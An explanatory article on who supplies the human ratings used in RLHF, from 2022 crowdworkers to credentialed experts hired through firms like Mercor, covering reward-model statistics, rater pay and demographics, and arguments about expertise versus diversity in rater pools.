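# From Crowdworkers to Credentialed Experts: Whose Judgment Trains AI Models

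## How human ratings train a model, and who gave them before 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Developers pay raters (also called annotators or labelers in research papers) to write sample answers, compare answers or grade them. The raters behind one dataset form its rater pool. Until about 2023, developers relied mainly on general online workers, many of them crowdworkers, who take small jobs through platforms that require no professional qualifications. Since then, developers have increasingly hired doctors, lawyers, PhDs and professional writers. How much this change matters depends on how ratings get into a model and who the earlier raters were.

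### From a choice to a score

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text will continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeding. A model trained with RLHF and related methods stopped after a two-sentence answer.

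OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its recipe for this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the steps:

1. Raters wrote their own answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts.
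3. OpenAI fitted a second model, the reward model, to these rankings, so that it could give any answer a score that predicts what a rater would prefer.
4. The chatbot wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts from customers, the reward model scored them, and the training pushed the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that imitated the raters.

The reward model replaced the human raters in step 4, so it applied whatever it had learned from their choices to answers that none of them had seen.

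RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert distinguishes it from imitation and from a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In his account, RLHF mostly adds style, along with preferences that are hard to put into numbers. A rater's taste therefore matters more in this stage than in those where an answer is either right or wrong.

The raw material is preference data. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, one record usually holds a prompt, the answer that the rater preferred and the answer that the rater rejected. Most developers turn such records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results:

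P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The developer fits the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which in practice means minimizing −log P over all the records. For a single record, −log P is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the other and 1.31 if one point below, so fitting corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

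The standard version does not record who chose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that this assumes each choice comes from a person drawn at random from the population, whose bias is random error with the same spread for everyone. If 70 raters in 100 always prefer a blunt answer and 30 always prefer a gentle one, the fitted gap is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 points in favor of bluntness. A hundred identical raters who each pick the blunt answer seven times in ten produce the same gap. In both cases step 4 trains the chatbot to be blunt. If the developer then hires a different pool that splits 30 to 70, the gap favors gentleness by the same amount, and nothing in the dataset shows that hiring caused the change.

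Clever statistics cannot always repair this afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues: when raters differ and the data hold only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data identifies the types of rater behind them. An analyst would need rankings of at least three answers. (OpenAI's raters did rank between four and nine at a time, but OpenAI broke the rankings into pairs to train the reward model.)

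Some methods account for differences between raters. *MiCRo* (2025) starts from the finding that a single reward function fits a divided population badly, and uses a mixture of reward functions instead, one for each hidden subgroup. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a mental-health dataset labeled by clinicians, uses a version of Bradley–Terry with separate parameters for each rater, which is possible only because the dataset records which clinician gave each label. Leaving the rater out is therefore a convention, and a developer who wanted to know how its experts differ from its crowdworkers could keep a record of who gave each label.

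### Measuring agreement

Whether raters form one population or several depends partly on how often they agree. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two people give the same judgment. This overstates their agreement, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With a chance level of 50 percent, a raw figure of 73 percent becomes 0.46.

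For grades on a scale, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. It has a single-rater version and an averaged version. If one rater's grades have an ICC of 0.30, the mean of ten such raters has an ICC of 0.81, by the formula k × ICC/(1 + (k − 1) × ICC) for k raters. A high averaged ICC shows that the panel's mean is steady, but the raters may still disagree considerably.

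### OpenAI's contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contract raters through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared the results with its researchers' own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies on a seven-point scale, looking for an average of about six. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

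OpenAI selected its raters for tact and for how closely their judgments matched the researchers', without regard to degrees or licenses. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model follows the preferences of these raters and of the OpenAI researchers who directed them through written instructions and a shared chat room for hard cases. The instructions mattered a good deal. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Any later comparison of rater pools has to hold the instructions fixed to separate the effect of the raters from the effect of what they were asked to do.

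OpenAI also sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper that applies survey research methods to AI training data, highlights that 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent Bangladeshi. Another 17 percent were American, and one respondent came from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Colombia and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35.

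The answers on education are less well known. Of the 19 respondents, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's, two had stopped at high school, and none had a doctorate. This doesn't fit well with the idea that developers replaced raters without degrees with raters who had them. The respondents were fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors, and better-educated people may have been more likely to answer a voluntary survey. But even if none of the others had a degree, which is unlikely, more than 40 percent of the contractors would still have had one. The survey doesn't show what they had studied or whether they ever rated answers in that subject.

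The contractors often did not rate specialist questions at all. Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, though some raters used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak. Where raters followed the instruction, a doctor or lawyer hired later would be filling a gap in the data rather than overruling a layperson's rating. The contractors did rate everyday questions of tone, tact or politics, so an expert's judgment on those would compete with theirs.

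Swapping some of OpenAI's contractors for others made little difference to the results. Any two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, though this disagreement seldom shows up in the data because, to limit costs, only one person judged most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. A separate set of raters, who had skipped the screening test and produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. However, all the raters came from the same two suppliers, so these results cannot show what would happen with a very different pool, such as cardiologists.

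### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that was "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let the raters decide what those words meant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic did tell raters that lying is not helpful, and its longer instructions used the help that "a friend or subject-expert" would give as the standard.

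The raters came from Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only US workers with the "Masters" qualification, a platform status unrelated to university degrees. It had also tried workers from other countries and judged their work considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Bai and colleagues did not filter raters by their agreement with the researchers or with one another. They later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63 percent of comparisons, which they call poor. With the same coin-flip correction, the agreement is 0.26. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking.

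When Anthropic reviewed its workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. It decided whom to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. Bai and colleagues present the reasoning as a guess that people who write well and raise interesting subjects probably also judge answers well. That may be true, but fluent, sophisticated English also depends on schooling and class, so a developer that hires on it is selecting for background, whether or not it asks for a diploma.

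The best figures on the education of Anthropic's workers come from a related project. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, who tried to draw harmful answers out of models. Of the 115 who completed a survey, 40 (34.8 percent) had high school or some college as their highest education. That is a much larger share than OpenAI's two in nineteen, though a majority may still have had degrees. About 50 people carried out about 80 percent of the attacks, but their education is unknown because the survey was anonymous and Anthropic could not link anyone's background to their work.

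Who the raters are may affect the ratings they give. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which raters' age and education affected whether they saw a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack, and other work in which conservative raters flagged anti-Black language less often. They worry about selection bias, because the traits that lead someone to take up rating work may also shape the ratings. They suspect that RLHF is especially vulnerable, since choosing the better of two answers is often a matter of opinion. For RLHF, this is a hypothesis drawn from surveys and from labeling tasks such as spotting hate speech. The same mechanism would apply to well-paid, highly educated raters such as surgeons.

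Anthropic's own results support hiring raters who know the subject. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a search. The other was fluent and detailed, but wrongly claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward model scored the fluent reply far higher. It had never trained on replies written by the researchers, which may explain part of the error, but a rater who knew the Electoral College would have had no trouble choosing the better reply.

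Hiring raters for their credentials can help correct mistakes of that kind, but it also selects people by profession, income and country. What changed in the data and the models when companies began hiring this way? Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 17 already had degrees, so it isn't enough to say that raters became educated.

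## Who the raters are now: surveys, company figures and reporting

The companies that supply raters have changed more visibly than the raters' schooling. Mercor, now one of the largest suppliers of credentialed experts, did not exist when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Its founders started it in 2023 to match freelance coders in India with American companies, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. AI developers then asked it to find professionals who could produce training data, and that became its business. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

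凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, explains where the demand for experts came from. Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. A computer can't check a financial analysis or advertising copy that way, so developers began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) makes the same case in order to sell Mercor's services. Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, argues that better models increase the demand for specialized knowledge, and says that large companies outside the AI industry now buy the services Mercor first built for AI developers.

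### How much money is involved

Most of the growth figures come from the companies or from people close to them. Inc. Russia, relaying an August 2026 TechCrunch report, gives sales figures for Mercor, Handshake and Micro1, which hire doctors, lawyers and scientists on contract. Together with the funding news, these figures give a rough timeline.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mercor starts as a recruitment service | NDTV |
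| August 2024 | Mercor's sales run at about $1 million a year (dated by counting back the 27 months that Foody gives) | NDTV |
| June 2025 | Meta buys 49 percent of Scale AI, at a valuation of about $29 billion | NDTV |
| October 2025 | Mercor raises $350 million at a valuation of about $10 billion | CNA |
| Early to mid 2026 | Handshake passes $1 billion a year in sales, and Mercor reaches $2 billion | Inc. Russia |
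| August 2026 | Micro1 reaches $500 million a year, up from $100 million eight months earlier | Inc. Russia |
| November 2026 | Foody announces sales of $3 billion a year | NDTV |

Scale AI and Surge AI employed many of the people who wrote and rated answers for the first ChatGPT. Both are still worth more than Mercor, according to the latest available figures. Forbes values Surge at about $24 billion.

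The sales are "gross" figures, meaning everything customers pay before the supplier pays its experts. Inc. Russia's article says that Micro1 keeps 60 to 70 percent, but also puts its net revenue at $150 million to $200 million out of $500 million, which is 30 to 40 percent. The lower share fits better with what Mercor pays out. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That would be about $1.5 billion a year, or nearly three quarters of the $2 billion in annual sales Mercor had reached by then.

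The $3 billion figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Foody reported $250 million for the latest month, but Mercor has not yet sold $3 billion in a year, and customers in this business can cancel a project within days.

The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated the 2024 world market for data annotation at $8.2 billion to $15.1 billion in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study that Scale AI paid for. Oxford Economics got the low figure by adding up companies' published revenues and the high one by averaging market research reports. Both include work unrelated to chatbots, such as labeling images for self-driving cars. Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 now sell at a combined rate of about $4.5 billion a year, which is more than half of the low estimate for 2024, or 30 percent of the high one. The years and probably the accounting differ, but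 expert work is clearly a large part of the industry now.

### How many experts there are

Headcounts are less certain than sales. Three articles give a figure of 30,000 for Mercor's workers, but each uses it differently. A Wall Street Journal article, also published by Mint, said in January 2026 that Mercor had hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. According to 凤凰网, about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform in a given week. According to the New York Times article, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors every day. These figures are unlikely all to be right, since projects are short and people come and go, and no outside body has checked any of them.

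Mercor also claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If about 30,000 are working at any time, they make up about 0.6% of the network. The five million presumably includes everyone who has ever signed up, so it is a poor guide to whose judgments end up in a model.

Even the smaller number is about 750 times the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT. But Mercor divides its experts among many customers and projects, and they often don't know which model they are training. One expert, whom The Verge calls Katya, lost her work in content marketing to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Her managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never told her what the data was for. This secrecy makes it hard for outside researchers to match a survey of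 raters to a particular chatbot.

### Degrees and what raters do with them

The most useful evidence on raters' education is a survey in the same Scale AI study. In October 2025, Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of US raters on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. It kept 914 responses after removing contradictory and incomplete ones. Of these raters, 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42 percent of the US workforce. About 41 percent had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 17 percent of the workforce.

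How much raters' education has risen since 2022 depends on which earlier group is used for comparison. Outlier's raters look better educated than Anthropic's US crowdworkers, since about 16 percent of Outlier's raters lack a bachelor's degree, against at least 35 percent of the crowdworkers surveyed. They look no better educated than the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, although 9 percent of Outlier's raters have a doctorate and none of OpenAI's respondents did, which is the clearest difference between those two groups. The earlier samples are small, and all three come from different platforms.

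Scale AI had an interest in the results and was consulted on the questions. Answering was voluntary, and Oxford Economics gives no response rate. Random selection still makes this survey stronger than those that recruited through social media. Its main limit is that it covers one platform in one country. Outlier also employs people elsewhere, and workers in Egypt and Latin America have named it to other researchers, so the 84 percent figure may not hold for Outlier as a whole.

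Raters with degrees don't necessarily use them in their projects. Oxford Economics asked raters which kind of project they contributed to most. Language came first with 21 percent, then creative writing with 18 percent and "generalist projects" with 13 percent. Biology had 6 percent, mathematics 5 percent and coding 4 percent. Medicine and law do not appear as separate categories, though they may be part of the 18 percent under "others". Some of the creative writers are probably professionals working in their own field, but language and generalist projects alone were the main work of about a third of raters.

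When Oxford Economics asked raters which skills mattered most, 94 percent chose attention to detail and accuracy, and only 39 percent chose subject expertise in a field such as medicine or law. But 77 percent said they were drawn to the work because it let them apply their academic skills. Those answers are compatible if "academic skills" means careful reading and clear writing, which people learn in almost any degree.

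In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a biologist with a PhD said the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. The study was published by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. This is one person's account, and the study does not show how common the experience is. It matters for anyone who reads "rated by PhDs" on a dataset, because a biologist's training contributes very little to rating travel advice.

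### A better-paid tier above the old one

Surveys from 2024 and 2025 still found many low-paid raters, so experts had not replaced them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, which comes to $22,620 a year at the median of 29 paid hours a week. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid. Many spent unpaid hours at their computers waiting for tasks.

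The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. That probably attracted people with complaints, so the results can't be treated as a national average. But they show that American companies still pay around $15 an hour for rating work, including work on current chatbots. Several respondents worked on Google projects through contractors such as GlobalLogic, rating AI models' answers for accuracy and tone.

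Some of these workers also judge specialist answers. Citing a TechCrunch article, AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google used to encourage raters to skip content they lacked the expertise to assess, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. In 2022, OpenAI had generally told its contractors to skip such items. While some developers were hiring doctors to assess medical answers, Google was relying more on non-specialists, at least for some of its ratings.

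Low-paid work also exists inside the companies that advertise experts. After Mercor's client cancelled Katya's first project, Mercor offered her another, in which she rated how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. Crowdworkers did the same kind of ordinary rating work in 2022. AI Productivity, a website that cites few sources for its account, says Mercor had about 5,000 people on a project called Musen before moving them to a similar one at lower pay. If that number is right, Musen employed about a sixth of Mercor's 30,000 workers.

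Outside the United States, pay is far lower. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) draws on 639 complete survey responses collected in 2024 from Egyptians on Microworkers and Clickworker, two platforms for small online tasks. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour and about $59 a month, 40 percent of Egypt's minimum wage. Some of their tasks had little to do with training AI, such as liking posts on social media, so the survey covers low-paid online work more broadly.

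At the other end of the pay range, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports job advertisements offering several hundred times the Egyptian rate. The figures below are not fully comparable, because an advertised maximum is weak evidence of what most people earn.

| Raters | Hourly pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys, October 2026 | up to $400 | advertised maximum | EconoTimes |
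| Dermatologists at Mercor | up to $250 | reported maximum | Mint |
| Poets at Mercor | up to $150 | reported maximum | Mint |
| A video editor at Mercor | up to $45 | offer to one worker | Mint |
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 | median in a union survey | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Egyptian platform workers, 2024 | $1.22 | average in a survey | Raymond and colleagues |

Mercor's average pay is probably much closer to the middle of this table than to the top. Payments of $4 million a day to 30,000 people come to about $133 per person, or roughly three hours' work at $45 an hour.

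The evidence therefore fits the addition of an expert tier much better than the replacement of crowdworkers. It can't show whether the crowdworker tier is shrinking, because nobody has surveyed the same platforms year after year. There are some signs that it is. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, argues that low-skilled annotation tasks have become scarcer as developers look for smaller, better datasets. In her survey of 30 Latin American annotators, infrequent work was among the women's main complaints. But the sample is small, and Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data-labeling company.

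### Country and language

Education does not explain who gets into the better-paid tier. Raymond and colleagues report that 70 percent of their Egyptian respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. (The counts they print, 496 of 671, give 74 percent.) The share among Outlier's American raters was not much higher, at 84 percent, yet the Egyptians earned about a twelfth of the median in the US union survey. Degrees were already common among platform workers in a 2018 International Labour Organization survey that Raymond and colleagues cite, where 57 percent of 3,500 workers in 75 countries had one.

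The Egyptian workers think their nationality counts against them. One told a focus group that tasks paying $20 in Egypt pay $450 abroad. Raymond and colleagues did not check this claim against actual listings, so it is evidence only of what workers believe. Some thought hiding their qualifications would help them get work. One asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

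Payment problems can also drive away many workers, even on platforms that accept people from every country. One Egyptian worker described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release their earnings, then waiting again for the money to reach a payment card. Local banks had told the worker that they no longer dealt with PayPal. Another 120 respondents said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money.

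Pay also depends on which variety of a language people speak. Mushro writes that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America, and that customers strongly prefer European Spanish. She gives no dataset for the threefold difference. If the preference is common, models would also learn less from the way people talk in Latin America, where most Spanish speakers live.

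Mushro also says that platforms reserve their best-paid tasks, such as writing out chains of reasoning, for people with existing credentials or links to a company. This would partly filter people by location, because those in poorer countries may have the knowledge but lack a qualification or employer that an American platform recognizes. Her 30 responses can't establish how often that happens.

The share of credentialed experts who live in the United States is unknown. Oxford Economics estimates that the country accounts for about a third of revenue in the world market, but this doesn't show where raters live. Most of the professionals reporters have interviewed are American, including a video editor in Houston and a doctor in San Francisco, but American reporters wrote most of the articles. None of these surveys covers expert raters in several countries, so they don't show whether hiring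 experts has made the data more American.

### Successful professionals or people out of work?

Reporters often describe expert raters as victims of a bad job market, as in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Some raters fit this description. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist, lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years. He told the Wall Street Journal that he now spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles for Mercor. Another rater, Katya, had been saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment when her first project ended without warning.

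Other experts have good jobs and want extra money. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and spends about ten more on Mercor's projects. It also describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, who makes as much in 20 hours for Mercor as in 40 hours at her main job. Kozak doesn't fit neatly into either group. She has secure work in a profession that requires a degree, but earning twice as much per hour from a second job suggests that her salary is modest.

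The Scale AI survey gives a rough count for Outlier's US raters. Half had a regular job or their own business: 23 percent worked full-time, 12 percent worked part-time, and 15 percent were self-employed. Another 16 percent did only freelance work and were looking for a job, while 9 percent did only freelance work and were not looking. The rest were mainly caregivers and students. Among those with a job or business, nearly a third held senior management or leadership positions. They made up about 16 percent of all the raters, roughly the same share as the freelancers looking for a job.

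Laid-off professionals are therefore a substantial minority on Outlier. The survey may undercount them, because it had no question about job loss and some of the part-time and self-employed raters may want more work than they have. It also provides little evidence of financial need. 87 percent used the money for rising living costs or regular bills, which comfortable households have too. Better evidence is that 13 percent would take on more debt if the work stopped, and 16 percent would draw down their savings.

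Nondisclosure agreements make all these accounts less complete. Most of the workers in the union study stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, as did Katya and most of the others in The Verge's article. A well-paid surgeon with a single Mercor contract has little reason to risk talking to a reporter, so unhappy people may be overrepresented in the press. Scale AI's emails have the opposite weakness, since they probably miss many people who quit or were suspended. In the union survey, 31 percent of workers had been suspended, though mostly at other companies.

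These raters have little power over the terms of their work, despite their professional status. Mint reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. Laura Kittel, an academic looking for a job, read her contract as giving Mercor royalty-free rights to her past and future papers, and asked to change it. An AI assistant named Melvin told her she could not. Mercor says the clause covers only material that a worker chooses to use in a project.

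Expert raters differ widely in income and security, from hospital doctors to people struggling to pay rent, but they are much more alike in education. A laid-off journalist and a senior manager may earn very different amounts, but both have spent years in universities and offices where people write and argue in similar ways. If those habits affect which answers they prefer, hiring more people from the same schools and professions will not add much variety to their judgments, even if their incomes differ. The surveys can't test this because they don't record how people rate answers.

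## What a rater's judgment is for: arguments about expertise and representation

Whether it matters that expert raters resemble one another depends on what a developer wants from them. If a cancer patient asks a chatbot whether to stop chemotherapy, an oncologist can check the survival figures in the answer. But the oncologist may be no better than anyone else at guessing whether people in Manila would find the answer's tone cold, and expertise can't settle how much three more months of life are worth. A rater who picks the better of two answers combines all these judgments in a single choice.

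### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three things a developer might be asking for.

In the role he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Raters should choose what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule a rater they disagree with. OpenAI's 2022 contractors mostly had this role, since OpenAI screened them for agreement with its researchers.

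In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to change their minds when a rater disagrees. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers in this role because Anthropic mostly left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to them.

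In the authority role, raters settle a question on the public's behalf as a group, and no single rater has the authority to do so. Their choice counts because of who they are, and it gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is wrong. Coyne, who compares such a group to a "mini-legislature," requires that it be a random or representative selection of the population and that the company agree to follow its decisions, much as a government creates an independent agency and then leaves it alone.

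The role determines how a developer should run the whole process. This table condenses Coyne's recommendations, with the evidence role split in two.

| Role | Who qualifies | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with one another | Take the majority choice and treat disagreement as noise |
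| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See how far the raters agree | The majority choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | Majority rule is the usual start, but minorities may need extra weight |

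The advice against checking agreement makes sense because honest raters can disagree, though researchers usually treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. Suppose 60 percent of a country finds a joke offensive and 40 percent does not. Two randomly chosen people who honestly report their own reactions will agree only 52 percent of the time, barely more often than two coin flips would match. A developer who drops the dissenters to raise that figure discards the information it paid for. A majority vote also loses the view of the 40 percent, because it records the joke simply as offensive.

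Some roles conflict. A company can't ask people to decide for the public and then dismiss those who disagree with its staff. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want to get the facts right, in which case they should hire people who know the facts, whether or not those people think like them. This exception probably covers much of the hiring of doctors and lawyers. Evidence and authority can go together. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select them.

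Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. In 2022, OpenAI told its contractors to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but a contractor could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or the standards of some community. Coyne suspects such confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to defer to experts or the public while it keeps control of the result. For example, a company might advertise its panel of doctors but keep only those who agree with its staff.

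### What a credential adds

Credentials help most when a rater has to judge facts. Coyne gives the example of medication dosage, which a chatbot's designers have no special knowledge of. A license is imperfect evidence that someone knows the right dose, but far better than a platform's record of completed tasks.

Credentials help much less when the question is one of opinion, because a panel of doctors is a good sample only of doctors. Expertise can still matter, but the relevant expert is someone like a pollster or a local journalist, who might predict a community's reaction well. When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, a degree matters only if it helps them judge as the designers would.

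A credential doesn't give a rater authority to decide for others, and requiring one makes a representative panel impossible. In the United States, a pool restricted to graduates would leave out more than half of all workers. Crowdworkers never had this authority either, because they volunteered on a platform and a company chose among them, so replacing them with experts didn't take away a public mandate. Developers may have lost some evidence about ordinary opinion, if the crowdworkers were a better sample of the public than the experts are.

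Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make a stronger case for breadth in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They want developers to preserve disagreement among raters for its own sake, as a record of the variety of human values. They distinguish this disagreement from error, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. They report that raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of examples in two public preference datasets, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They recommend that a rater pool reflect the diversity of the population the model will serve, and that datasets include every rater's answer. Their argument is persuasive for tone or for the balance between brevity and detail, but it doesn't extend to a dosage question, where a minority of raters may be wrong.

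Even on factual matters, a broad range of raters can provide a kind of expertise. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a certain social position can notice harms that outsiders miss. A wheelchair user will find faults in travel advice that a geographer overlooks. A representative panel of 50 people might include no wheelchair users, so a developer looking for such faults needs a deliberately varied pool, which may be quite unlike the population.

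### Skill against breadth, in numbers

The trade between skill and breadth has an exact form when the answer is a number. It is called the diversity prediction theorem. If n people make guesses s₁ to sₙ, the average guess is c and the truth is θ, then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Each person's error is the sum of two parts, the distance from the guess to the group's average and the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero across the group because the distances above and below the group's average cancel out. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is Pythagoras's theorem in n dimensions.

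Here are three groups guessing a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Group | Guesses | Average guess | Average individual error, squared | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12, 12, 13 | 12.33 | 5.67 | 0.22 | 5.44 |
| Scattered crowd | 4, 9, 18 | 10.33 | 33.67 | 33.56 | 0.11 |
| Crowd with a shared mistake | 15, 16, 17 | 16 | 36.67 | 0.67 | 36 |

Individual members of the scattered crowd have about six times the experts' average squared error, but the average of their guesses is almost exactly right because their errors cancel. Members of the third group are only slightly less accurate than those of the scattered crowd, but they all guess too high, so averaging removes almost none of their error. As a group, the experts are less accurate than the scattered crowd and much more accurate than the third group.

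Making a pool of raters more varied does not always make its average judgment more accurate. Romaniega shows that variance and individual error depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If one member of the crowd guesses 30 instead of 18, the variance rises from 33.56 to 126.89, but the squared error of the average also rises, from 0.11 to 18.78. The blog post *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that when the members of two groups are equally accurate on average, the more varied group has the more accurate average. A developer choosing between cardiologists and the general public is rarely choosing between equally accurate groups.

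Shared mistakes also limit the value of hiring more people. Slides by Scott Page, who made the theorem well known, include a companion formula that gives the expected squared error of a group's average as B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n. B is the average bias, Var is the average variance of one person's error, and Cov is the average covariance, which measures how much people's errors move together. Take 100 unbiased raters with a variance of 9 each. If their errors are unrelated, the expected squared error is 0.09. If the covariance is 4, it is 4.05, and no number of extra raters will bring it below 4. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks could share errors this way, as could crowdworkers who all look up an answer on the same website.

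If five raters choosing between two answers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84 percent of the time, which beats one expert who is right 80 percent of the time. But if most laypeople believe a fluent falsehood, so that each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, is based on this reasoning, and Coyne relies on the theorem when he accepts majority choices for factual questions. A crowd therefore has an advantage only when its members are right more often than wrong, which is least likely on specialist questions.

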